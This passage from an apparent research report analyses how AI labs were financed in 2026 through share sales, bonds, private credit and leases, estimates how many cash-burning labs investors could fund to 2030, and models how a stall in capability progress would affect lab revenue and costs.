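By early September, SpaceX's share price had fallen to less than half its peak, according to *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak* (Holloway, 2026). It then recovered, but it was 28 cents below the offer price at the end of October, according to *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 soon after trading opened on 19 November. They closed at just over $97 that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 the next. They fell to $73.85 the following week, then recovered to $106.45 by 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record high, then fell almost 8% from it before 10 a.m. (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

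The two sales show that public investors can supply roughly $90 billion to one company in a single sale, but not that they would do so every year or for a company with much larger losses. Anthropic was close to break-even and growing extremely fast. Most of its existing shares are still locked up, and sales of those shares will compete for the same investors' money.

### Bonds, and why a lab pays more to borrow

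Bondholders receive fixed interest and get their money back when the bond matures. They gain nothing extra if the borrower does very well, so they care mainly about whether it can pay. Hyperscalers suit them because their other businesses earn large, steady profits.

The hyperscalers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold less than $50 billion of bonds in each year from 2018 to 2024, but $228.8 billion between January and 8 October 2026, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). Estimates for the full year run as high as $296 billion.

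Totals for all AI-related borrowing are larger and depend on how it is defined. EconoTimes reports a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026. A Federal Reserve measure had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion for all of 2023.

This borrowing is now large enough to affect the whole bond market. According to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026), hyperscalers and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the growth in global bond sales in the first ten months of 2026. Amazon became the world's fourth-largest issuer. These companies now compete with governments funding their deficits, and interest rates could rise for everyone if both keep borrowing more. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, has warned that AI spending is already adding to inflation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223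 Billion Bond Surge*.

A company's credit rating can limit how much it can borrow. Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in about a year, and it had $31.3 billion of cash, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds can buy only investment-grade bonds, so Oracle would lose many of its lenders after one more downgrade.

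A lab without a credit rating has no access to most of those lenders in the first place, and the others charge it more. Let *i* be the interest rate at which a lender breaks even on a one-year loan, *f* the rate on safe government debt, *p* the chance that the borrower defaults and *R* the amount the lender recovers per dollar if it does. Then:

*(1 − p) × (1 + i) + p × R = 1 + f*

The table uses a safe rate of 4% and invented default risks.

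| Borrower | Chance of default | Recovered per dollar | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | 0.2% | $0.30 | 4.1% |
| Larch, with nothing pledged | 5% | $0.30 | 7.9% |
| Larch, with its chips pledged | 5% | $0.60 | 6.3% |
| Larch, with a hyperscaler's guarantee | at most 0.2% | $0.30 | at most 4.1% |

The guarantee has the largest effect, because the lender loses money only if both Larch and the hyperscaler fail to pay. Actual rates are higher than these because lenders also want a reward for taking the risk. Anthropic pays 9% on its loans from Broadcom.

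### How hyperscalers borrow for the labs

A hyperscaler can finance a lab indirectly by selling bonds at a low interest rate to pay for a data centre, then renting it to the lab. The rent covers the interest and, if all goes well, leaves a profit. The bondholders are partly funding the lab's training runs, but the hyperscaler has to repay them even if the lab stops paying rent. This is one reason Google and Amazon wanted minimum payments from Anthropic.

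Hyperscalers can also help other companies borrow. Meta has a contract to buy any computing capacity that the cloud company Nebius can't sell to others. Nebius executive Marc Boroditsky said in a sponsored discussion that The Information published that this lets the company "utilize Meta's credit". Lenders know that Meta, which has plenty of money, will pay for the chips if Nebius can't find other customers.

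Nvidia similarly backs builders with guarantees. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the largest, worth up to $105 billion, for a campus in Ohio that the energy company SB Energy is developing. Nvidia has to pay if a specified tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, then shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia is helping to create customers for its own chips, but it would have to pay when demand for them was likely to be falling.

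These arrangements make borrowing much cheaper, but they shift the risk of a lab's failure to a larger company rather than removing it. The total amount labs can borrow this way therefore depends on how much risk a few large companies will accept.

### Private credit and leases

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. The funds charge more than bondholders and usually want the right to take the chips, buildings or rental contracts if the borrower stops paying. Goldman Sachs calculated that private data-centre deals totalled nearly $200 billion between the start of 2025 and July 2026, according to 中财网. That is roughly $130 billion a year, though the total may include some share purchases.

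Lenders worry most about how long the chips will stay valuable. Companies often spread a chip's cost over six years, whereas a cable network can earn money for decades. If a lender expects a five-year loan to outlast the chips' value, it will ask for faster repayment or a higher rate. Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave said in the sponsored discussion that older Nvidia chips earn strong returns well past their expected life. CoreWeave borrows heavily against its chips, so it has an interest in persuading lenders of this. The shortage of computing has also probably helped old chips keep their value.

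Private credit funds can also run short of money. In early 2026 several of the largest refused some withdrawal requests, and withdrawals exceeded new investment in the first quarter. The Federal Reserve called the problem manageable but said it could reduce lending to some borrowers, according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks*.

Leases also provide capital, because a builder borrows the construction cost and the tenant repays it as rent. The Federal Reserve found in November that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not count as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt. More than $1 trillion of the total is for leases that have not begun.

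The $3 trillion is much less alarming than $3 trillion of debt would be, because it adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 15 years is worth about 48 cents today. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and about 4% was guarantees for other companies.

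Yet the total shows how much the companies depend on one another. A lab promises to rent computing from a cloud company, which promises to lease a building, and the builder uses the lease to get a loan. Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and their lenders, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If tenants stopped paying, pension funds, insurers and mutual funds would also lose money. The Federal Reserve has compared the buildout with the broadband investment boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

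### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Bomey reports that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value, about 21 times what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

The causes included tightening credit and investors' doubts that companies could keep up their AI spending. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also left in November after a scandal. Voters in that month's midterm elections backed moratoriums on new data centres, and US regulators began looking at Nvidia's accounting. On 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 14%, although the company had just reported strong earnings. Most of these causes had little to do with how good AI models were, so the supply of capital can shrink even while models are improving quickly.

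Anthropic completed its record sale while the market was falling, which suggests that investors were avoiding some AI companies more than others. It also helped that the company set its price on 18 November, two days before the worst of the selling. Companies usually postpone share sales during a plunge if they can, but a lab with only a few months of cash cannot wait long.

The lower price would have mattered less than the delay. At the late-November low of $73.85, Anthropic would have needed to sell about 12% more shares to raise the same amount, which would have reduced its owners' stake by about another 1% of the company. The greater danger would have been too few buyers at prices near that low.

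Public share prices also affect the valuations of private companies. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If an investor had applied Anthropic's revenue multiple to OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would have been worth about $980 billion at Anthropic's late-November low and about $1.65 trillion at Anthropic's high on 4 December, less than two weeks later. Investors would probably pay less for OpenAI, because it loses much more money and its revenue has stopped growing for now, but the valuation they started from would have moved just as much.

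## How many money-losing labs the markets can fund for five years

From 2026 to 2030, investors could probably fund three or four labs with losses like OpenAI's. They could fund seven if they kept investing at the record pace of 2026, but fewer than two if they invested $100 billion a year.

Each answer is the capital available over the five years divided by one lab's cash burn, taken here as $278 billion, OpenAI's July forecast for its own five years. The capital is new money from selling shares. It leaves out builders' loans for data centres because OpenAI's forecast mostly leaves out that construction too.

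### The money raised in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX raised about $420 billion in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had received about $114 billion in total by September 2025, according to figures in Heninger and Kidd (2025), *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. The table shows the 2026 amounts in billions of dollars and estimates how much went to labs that burn cash.

| Raise | Amount | Part for labs that burn cash |
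|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, funding round announced in March | 122.0 | 122 |
| Anthropic, funding rounds in February and May | 95.0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, November share sale and partners' purchases | 117.6 | 0 |
| SpaceX, June share sale | 85.7 | about 36 |
| Young labs, one year of funding | not included | about 37 |
| **Total** | **420.3** | **about 195** |

When OpenAI announced its $122 billion, investors had only promised the money, and The Information noted that much of it would arrive later. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares or made a major technical breakthrough. Neither had happened by the end of July, but Amazon paid anyway, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. It agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which allowed Amazon to sell cloud computing to OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese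 investment group, was due to pay its $30 billion in three parts by October. Most of the $122 billion has therefore probably arrived.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, before its share sale. Its operations already bring in more cash than they use, so it still has most of that money in reserve for future compute bills.

SpaceX's sale also paid for rockets and satellites, so the table counts only about $36 billion of it as AI money. That is the AI segment's annual equipment spending minus its annual revenue, both at the third-quarter rate.

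The young labs' figure comes from Radical Ventures, which reports that these labs raised about seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT, and did so over the latest year.

### Two bounds and a middle case

The next table gives the number of labs that investors could fund at three levels of capital and three levels of burn:

- $85 billion is what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027. A lab that then paid its own way would need no more.
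- $278 billion is OpenAI's forecast for all five years.
- $488 billion is what OpenAI would burn if it spent as planned but earned a quarter less revenue.

| Capital per year | $85 billion per lab | $278 billion per lab | $488 billion per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $420 billion | 24.7 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| $200 billion | 11.8 | **3.6** | 2.0 |
| $100 billion | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Investors are unlikely to supply $420 billion every year. Nearly half of the 2026 total came from the first public share sales of SpaceX and Anthropic, which each company can hold only once. Anthropic received half of the total, and investors might not have given as much to a lab with OpenAI's losses.

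A drop of three quarters, to $100 billion a year, would still leave nearly as much each year as the three labs had received in total by September 2025.

The middle row rounds up the $195 billion that went to labs that burn cash. It assumes no growth, although Heninger and Kidd found that the capital labs receive was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. On that trend, Anthropic would have received about $270 billion by July 2027, and it had already passed $240 billion in November 2026.

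The funding trend cannot last until 2030. It would give OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about $23 trillion by July of that year, while Heninger and Kidd put the holdings of all the world's sovereign wealth funds at $14.3 trillion. They also calculated that the three labs would account for over 60% of US venture capital by mid-2027. The size of the venture capital market has been less of a limit than it seemed in 2025, because suppliers and public shareholders provided about two thirds of the labs' 2026 funding.

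Labs differ a lot in size, so this estimate divides the middle case's $1 trillion among existing labs. OpenAI would take $278 billion, SpaceX's AI business would take about $180 billion at its present rate, and forty young labs might need $100 billion between them. That totals $558 billion. The remaining $442 billion would be enough for one more lab of OpenAI's size, or for the extra money OpenAI would need if its revenue fell a quarter short.

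With $500 billion, investors would have to choose which labs to fund. OpenAI and SpaceX would use $458 billion of it, and most of the young labs would get nothing. If OpenAI's revenue fell a quarter short, it alone would need almost all of the $500 billion.

Without the rent that Anthropic pays for computing, SpaceX's AI business would need about $280 billion over five years, the same as OpenAI's forecast cash burn.

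### What moves the estimate

The number of labs that markets can fund depends as much on each lab's cash burn as on the supply of capital, and forecasts of burn are poor. OpenAI underestimated its 2026 burn by $20 billion, and adding that amount to the burn per lab lowers the middle case from 3.6 labs to about 3.4.

A lab that breaks even early needs far less money, as the $85 billion column shows. But it may still compete with other labs for investors' money. Anthropic raised $213 billion in 2026 even though its operations were already generating cash, and some of the investors who bought its shares might otherwise have bought OpenAI's.

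Google and Meta fund their own labs, so this count excludes them. But profitable companies can burn cash too, as Alphabet does. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter, but its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was −$42.4 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is almost as much cash as OpenAI expects to burn in 2026.

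Amazon's investments in other companies come on top of that, because free cash flow excludes purchases of shares. Amazon has paid OpenAI $50 billion and Anthropic $18 billion of the up to $33 billion it promised Anthropic, as 张 reports. Amazon therefore competes with the standalone labs for investors' money.

Fund managers avoid putting too much money into companies that could all lose value at once. In March 2026 Rolfes suggested that investors hold at most 6% of their portfolio in Anthropic, 3% in xAI and 2% in OpenAI, with about 20% in all the AI companies that PitchBook ranked. If every investor followed the 2% limit, then to raise $278 billion OpenAI would need buyers who together owned at least $13.9 trillion, nearly as much as all sovereign wealth funds hold.

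Such limits are only advice, and they don't apply to everyone. A chip supplier buys a lab's shares partly to sell the lab chips. Index funds buy listed companies' shares roughly in proportion to each company's size, without judging the companies individually, which is one reason a listed lab can raise more than a private one.

### Young labs with billions and little revenue

Since the start of 2025, eight of the 40 or more young labs that Radical Ventures counts have each raised at least $1 billion in a single round, as have five other model developers in North America and Europe, excluding the frontier labs. The number keeps growing. In early December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a start-up that has hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee.

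Chinese labs are also raising outside money. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of June 2026* (2026).

Young labs rarely publish accounts, so their cash burn is a guess. MiniMax and Z.ai, which do, spent about $190 million and $370 million a year on research compute in 2025. Radical Ventures estimates that compute is well over half of a young lab's spending. A typical young lab might therefore burn around $0.5 billion a year, though many probably burn less. At that rate, 40 labs would burn $100 billion in five years, a tenth of the capital in the middle case.

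Young labs are cheap to fund only while they stay small. Their investors hope that one will, like Anthropic, raise tens of billions of dollars and build a model as good as the leaders'. If three of the 40 did this and each then needed $85 billion, together they would need $255 billion, almost as much as OpenAI needs.

Young labs compete with the large labs for some of the same money. Nvidia has invested in more model developers than any venture fund, according to Radical Ventures, and it owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. But many venture funds that back young labs could not supply a meaningful part of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Young and large labs probably compete more for researchers and chips. Radical Ventures considers guaranteed access to computing for several years a tighter constraint than capital.

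Radical Ventures also says financing for these labs has been doubling every two quarters and came to about $26 billion in the latest two. At that rate, it would exceed $200 billion per half-year within 18 months, more than the middle case allows for all labs in a full year. Funding growth will have to slow soon, and labs that need another large round in 2028 may find investors much less eager than they were in 2026.

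Many young labs will probably drop out of the count within five years because a larger company buys them or hires their staff. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* predicted this in November 2025, arguing that competing at the frontier takes huge amounts of compute and a tolerance for long losses. Radical Ventures also treats a sale as the middle outcome, but warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking. The largest technology companies have already chosen partners, and regulators are looking more closely at deals in which a company hires a start-up's team instead of buying the whole business.

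### One more round, or years of public funding

In spring 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth around $900 billion, one argument was that labs could stay unprofitable for only about one more round of private funding, after which they would have to make a profit or sell shares to the public. In that round, a lab might raise another $250 billion to $500 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, but raising $1 trillion at a valuation of $4 trillion looked very unlikely.

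Investors with very large amounts of money tend to avoid risk, and a company already worth $4 trillion has limited room to grow. A tenfold rise in its shares would make it worth $40 trillion, nearly two thirds of the value of the whole US stock market in 2025.

Others replied that public investors want AI shares badly enough to keep funding the labs while revenue grows. They also argued that labs lose money mainly because they are buying computing for next year's customers. If so, a lab could become profitable soon after it stopped expanding, depending on how much computing it has already agreed to buy.

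Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence that public markets have plenty of money for labs. But it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion investors had been expecting over the summer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

OpenAI's experience fits the pessimistic argument better. Since September it has lowered the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it wants from $1.4 trillion or more to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Even the full $20 billion would be less than a tenth of the smallest "one more round" the pessimists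 thought possible.

Part of the problem is that OpenAI is asking new investors to accept a $1.25 trillion valuation, 47% above the $852 billion it was worth after its March round, while its revenue has been flat for two months. It might well fill the round at the old valuation. Raising its whole $45 billion burn for 2026 would dilute existing owners by about 3.6% at $1.25 trillion and 5.3% at $852 billion, which is manageable in either case.

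Investors also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which has more revenue and much smaller losses. Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion, only 12% above the valuation OpenAI wanted. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

OpenAI has postponed its planned share listing from autumn 2026 to the first half of 2027. It attributed the delay to public concern about the safety of fast-improving AI. Some investors attributed it to managers' fear that the stock market would not accept the company's losses, according to 财联社's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026). Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves.

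OpenAI also plans to borrow, which will be expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

So far, public investors have funded one lab that nearly covers its costs and one that belongs to a profitable rocket and satellite company, but no standalone lab that spends more than twice its revenue. OpenAI's listing will be the first test of whether they will. The result matters a great deal to the estimate, because without the $122 billion that OpenAI raised, funding for labs that burn cash would have been about $73 billion in 2026. At that rate, investors could fund only 1.3 labs of OpenAI's size for five years.

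### How the losses compare with Uber's

Uber is the usual example of a business that lost money for many years and then succeeded. OpenAI expects to burn more cash in 2026 than Uber lost in the 14 years before 2023, its first profitable year.

The table compares the amounts in billions of dollars, though they measure slightly different things. Uber's figure is its accounting losses, OpenAI's is its forecast cash burn, and Anthropic's is the money it had raised minus what it still held in June 2026.

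| | Amount | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, until its first profitable year | 32.5 | 14 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | 278 | 5 | 56 |
| Anthropic, from its founding to June 2026 | about 10 | 5 | 2 |

Anthropic used up less than a third as much money as Uber lost, so building a frontier lab does not always take record losses. It cost investors little partly because its revenue grew unusually fast and cloud companies paid for most of its data centres, but a new lab could not count on either.

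Uber's history supports the idea that public investors can be patient. The company listed its shares in May 2019, and its shareholders waited almost four years for a profitable year. But they were covering a few billion dollars annually, while OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, the year it plans to list.

Uber could also cut its costs more easily than a lab can. Many of those costs were driver payments and rider discounts, which it could reduce within months. It sold its self-driving car research unit in December 2020 and kept running its main business. A lab that sold its research unit would soon have an outdated model, and it might still owe money for computing.

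Investors also care which company comes out ahead. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes a Financial Times column suggesting that OpenAI's worst fear may be becoming "the Lyft to an Uber". Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had costs low enough to survive as a distant second. OpenAI's plan needs $350 billion of revenue in 2030, which would be very hard to reach as a distant second. According to the column, it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead.

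## What a stall in capability progress would do to income and costs

The estimate that investors could fund three or four labs with losses like OpenAI's relies on OpenAI's own forecast that its revenue will rise almost tenfold between 2026 and 2030. That is hard to imagine unless models keep getting more useful. If progress stalled, revenue would probably fall short of the forecast, but labs would also lose their main reason to spend so heavily on research. Their losses would be larger than forecast only if the missing revenue exceeded any savings on research.

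### Three events that can look like a stall

A lab's sales can slow for three quite different reasons:

- Every lab stops improving, and new models are hardly more useful than old ones.
- One lab falls behind, and its customers move to a rival.
- Models keep improving, but customers stop paying more for the improvement.

A lab could cut its research without falling behind its rivals only if progress stalled across the industry. A lab that has already fallen behind has to spend more to catch up, and a lab whose customers won't pay extra for better models still has to match its rivals' new ones.

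OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled over the same months. Customers were buying much more AI, but most of the new money went to Anthropic.

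Customers may stop paying more for better models once a cheaper one is good enough for the job. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. This engineer will find less and less difference between expensive and cheap models, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and will keep finding the expensive model better.

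The paper makes this precise. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance after training with *C* units of effective compute, which counts better hardware and methods as well as more chips. A cheap model's effective compute grows *a*-fold a year, because hardware and methods improve for everyone. A frontier lab also raises its spending every year, so its effective compute grows *b*-fold, with *b* larger than *a*. If both start at *C*₀, the gap between them after *t* years is:

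*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)

If *P* has a ceiling, as a test score out of 100 does, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If *P* has no ceiling, the frontier lab keeps a lead unless *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, which grows extremely slowly.

Suppose a frontier model and a cheap model both start out failing at 16% of tasks. The frontier model's failure rate halves every year and the cheap model's every two years. After four years they fail at 1% and 4% of tasks, and after eight years at 0.06% and 1%. The gap has shrunk from three percentage points to less than one, but the cheap model now fails 16 times as often as the frontier model, up from 4 times. A company that uses AI to sort its email would probably stop paying extra for the frontier model. A company whose agents take thousands of steps without supervision might still pay a lot more for it, because a single failure can ruin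 the whole task.

Those last improvements are also expensive. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

### No general stall is under way

AI models were still improving quickly in late 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Their employer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software.

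The growth rate of task lengths is more certain than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

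Progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study which found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

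*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November prospectus also warned investors that AI might soon speed up research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had not yet concluded that any existing model had reached that point and was still studying the data.

Evidence of AI progress is weaker for work that a computer can't mark as right or wrong. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

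Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend is a poor guide to real work. At an 80% success rate, the task length extrapolated from the trend is 33 times what models actually manage inside OpenAI and 41 times what they manage at Google. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

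Customers who buy AI for its judgement might therefore see almost a stall while those who buy it for coding see rapid progress. This helps the labs, because coding tools are among their best-selling business products.

### What would happen after progress stopped

In a stall, cheaper rivals would probably catch up with the leading labs within a year or so. Fogelson and colleagues note that open-weight models have often matched expensive closed models in less than a year. A leading lab now stays ahead by releasing a better model before rivals match its current one, which it couldn't do if progress stalled.

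The copies can be very cheap. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens, and Anthropic $3.00. Qwen matched or beat Claude on some benchmarks, though Alibaba chose those benchmarks and ran the tests. According to a Stanford report that Dubach cites, the gap between open and closed models on a leaderboard of people's preferences shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year.

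Prices would then fall. According to Epoch AI research that Dubach cites, the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900 depending on the task. The price of GPT-4's level of skill on doctoral-level science questions fell more slowly, from $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.10 three years later, or nearly sevenfold each year.

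Labs have grown despite these falling prices because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models and using them more. During a stall, the best model on sale would become cheaper every year, just as older models do now. Prices would probably fall more slowly than in the past, because some of the past decline came from better small models, and a stall would limit their improvement too.

Each model would also stay in use longer. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, but it needed ten or eleven to earn back its research cost. Longer use helps only if prices don't fall too fast. Suppose a model costs ten times its first month's gross profit to develop. If that profit then falls by 5% a month, the model earns back its cost in the fourteenth month, but at 10% a month it never quite does.

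Labs could then cut research by cancelling their largest training runs and many of the experiments that lead up to them. They would keep the research that makes models cheaper to run, because customers would now choose between labs on price.

A lab would find it hard to know when to cut its research spending. A disappointing model looks much the same whether the whole field has stalled or only that lab has, and labs book their computing a year or more ahead. A lab that cut too early would fall behind as soon as a rival found a way forward. Google and Meta could keep funding research with the profits from their other businesses, so a standalone lab could not count on all its rivals stopping when it did.

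Finally, chips already on order would lose value, because labs and cloud companies would have ordered them for growth that did not happen. Most of a data centre's cost is the building and the chips, so an owner with idle machines would accept almost any rent that covers electricity and upkeep. By one rough estimate, rents could fall to 20% to 30% of the level needed to pay back construction before owners began switching machines off.

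Low rents would help a lab that rents its computing month by month, but a lab with long contracts would keep paying the old price while its rivals served customers on cheaper machines.

### One lab's accounts

Alder, another invented lab, has revenue of 100. It spends 40 on serving customers, 60 on research compute, 15 on talent and 15 on everything else. These costs total 130, leaving a loss of 30. Alder's revenue already covers all of its computing, so its loss equals its spending on talent and everything else.

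| Case | Revenue | Serving | Research compute | Talent and other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | **−30** |
| Stall: prices hold, research compute halves | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | **0** |
| Stall: prices fall 40%, research compute halves | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | **−40** |
| Stall: prices fall 40%, contracts prevent the cut | 60 | 40 | 60 | 30 | **−70** |
| No stall: Alder falls behind and loses 40% of its business | 60 | 24 | 60 | 30 | **−54** |
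| No stall: customers pay no more, research compute doubles | 100 | 40 | 120 | 30 | **−90** |

If prices hold, Alder can break even by halving its research compute, but any price cut would then push it into a loss.

If prices fall by 40%, Alder loses more than it did before the stall, even after cutting research compute. It answers as many questions as before, so serving them still costs 40, and its gross margin drops from 60% to 33%. Alder would lose 10 even if it stopped spending on research compute altogether.

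If contracts also force Alder to keep paying for research compute it no longer wants, its loss reaches 70, more than twice the original.

The largest loss in the table comes when models keep improving but customers won't pay more, because Alder has to keep up with its rivals' research while its revenue stays flat. A general stall could reduce the losses of a lab in that position.

Alder's serving costs would probably fall too, as chips became cheaper to rent and engineers ran its models more efficiently. The next table shows Alder's result with research compute at 30 and use unchanged.

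| | Serving costs stay at 40 | Serving costs fall to 30 | Serving costs fall to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices hold** | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Prices fall 20%** | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| **Prices fall 40%** | −40 | −30 | −20 |

If contracts prevent the research cut, every result is 30 worse.

Lower prices would also increase use. If prices fell 40% and the cost of each answer stayed the same, customers would have to use Alder's models three times as much for Alder to break even. If the cost of each answer also halved, they would have to use them only one and a half times as much.

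### The case that labs would become profitable

Defenders of AI labs argue that the labs lose money mainly by preparing for next year's customers. If they are right, the labs' underlying business is already profitable, and they could spend less on research once growth stopped.

A lab with a gross margin of 50% that uses half of its computing to serve customers and half for research breaks even before salaries. Each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in two dollars, which pays for that dollar and for a dollar of research.

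Suppose the same lab expects to need three times as much computing next year. If it wants to use as much computing for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year, it needs one and a half times its entire present capacity for research alone. It will make a large loss even though its customers pay twice what it costs to serve them.

In general, if a lab spends *r* dollars on research compute for every dollar of serving, its revenue covers all its computing when its gross margin is at least:

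*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

At *r* = 3 the lab needs a 75% margin. If growth stops and *r* falls to 1, it needs 50%. Alder has *r* = 1.5 and a 60% margin, which is exactly enough.

A shortage of money would also hit many labs at once. If none of them could afford to build a better model, customers would keep buying the existing ones, with no better-funded rival to switch to. Individual labs might fail, but AI sales would continue. They could keep growing for a while, because companies need years to reorganize their work around tools they already have.

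Prices offer some support for this view. In spring 2026, independent cloud companies charged about $3.50 per million output tokens to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that was not far behind the best. The leading labs charged $12 to $25 for their flagship models. If those models cost about as much to run as DeepSeek's, the labs were earning a high margin on each answer.

The leading labs' models may cost far more to run than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token. A model that uses 20 times as many needs about 20 times as much calculation for every token it reads. The leading labs do not publish their models' sizes, so a high price is weak evidence of a high margin.

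### The case that the margin would disappear

The opposing argument is that customers pay high prices for a leading lab's model because it is better than the cheap ones. If everyone's models were equally good, AI would become a commodity like steel or electricity, and competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it. Cheaper chips and better engineering would not rescue the labs, because every lab would have them and would pass the savings on to customers.

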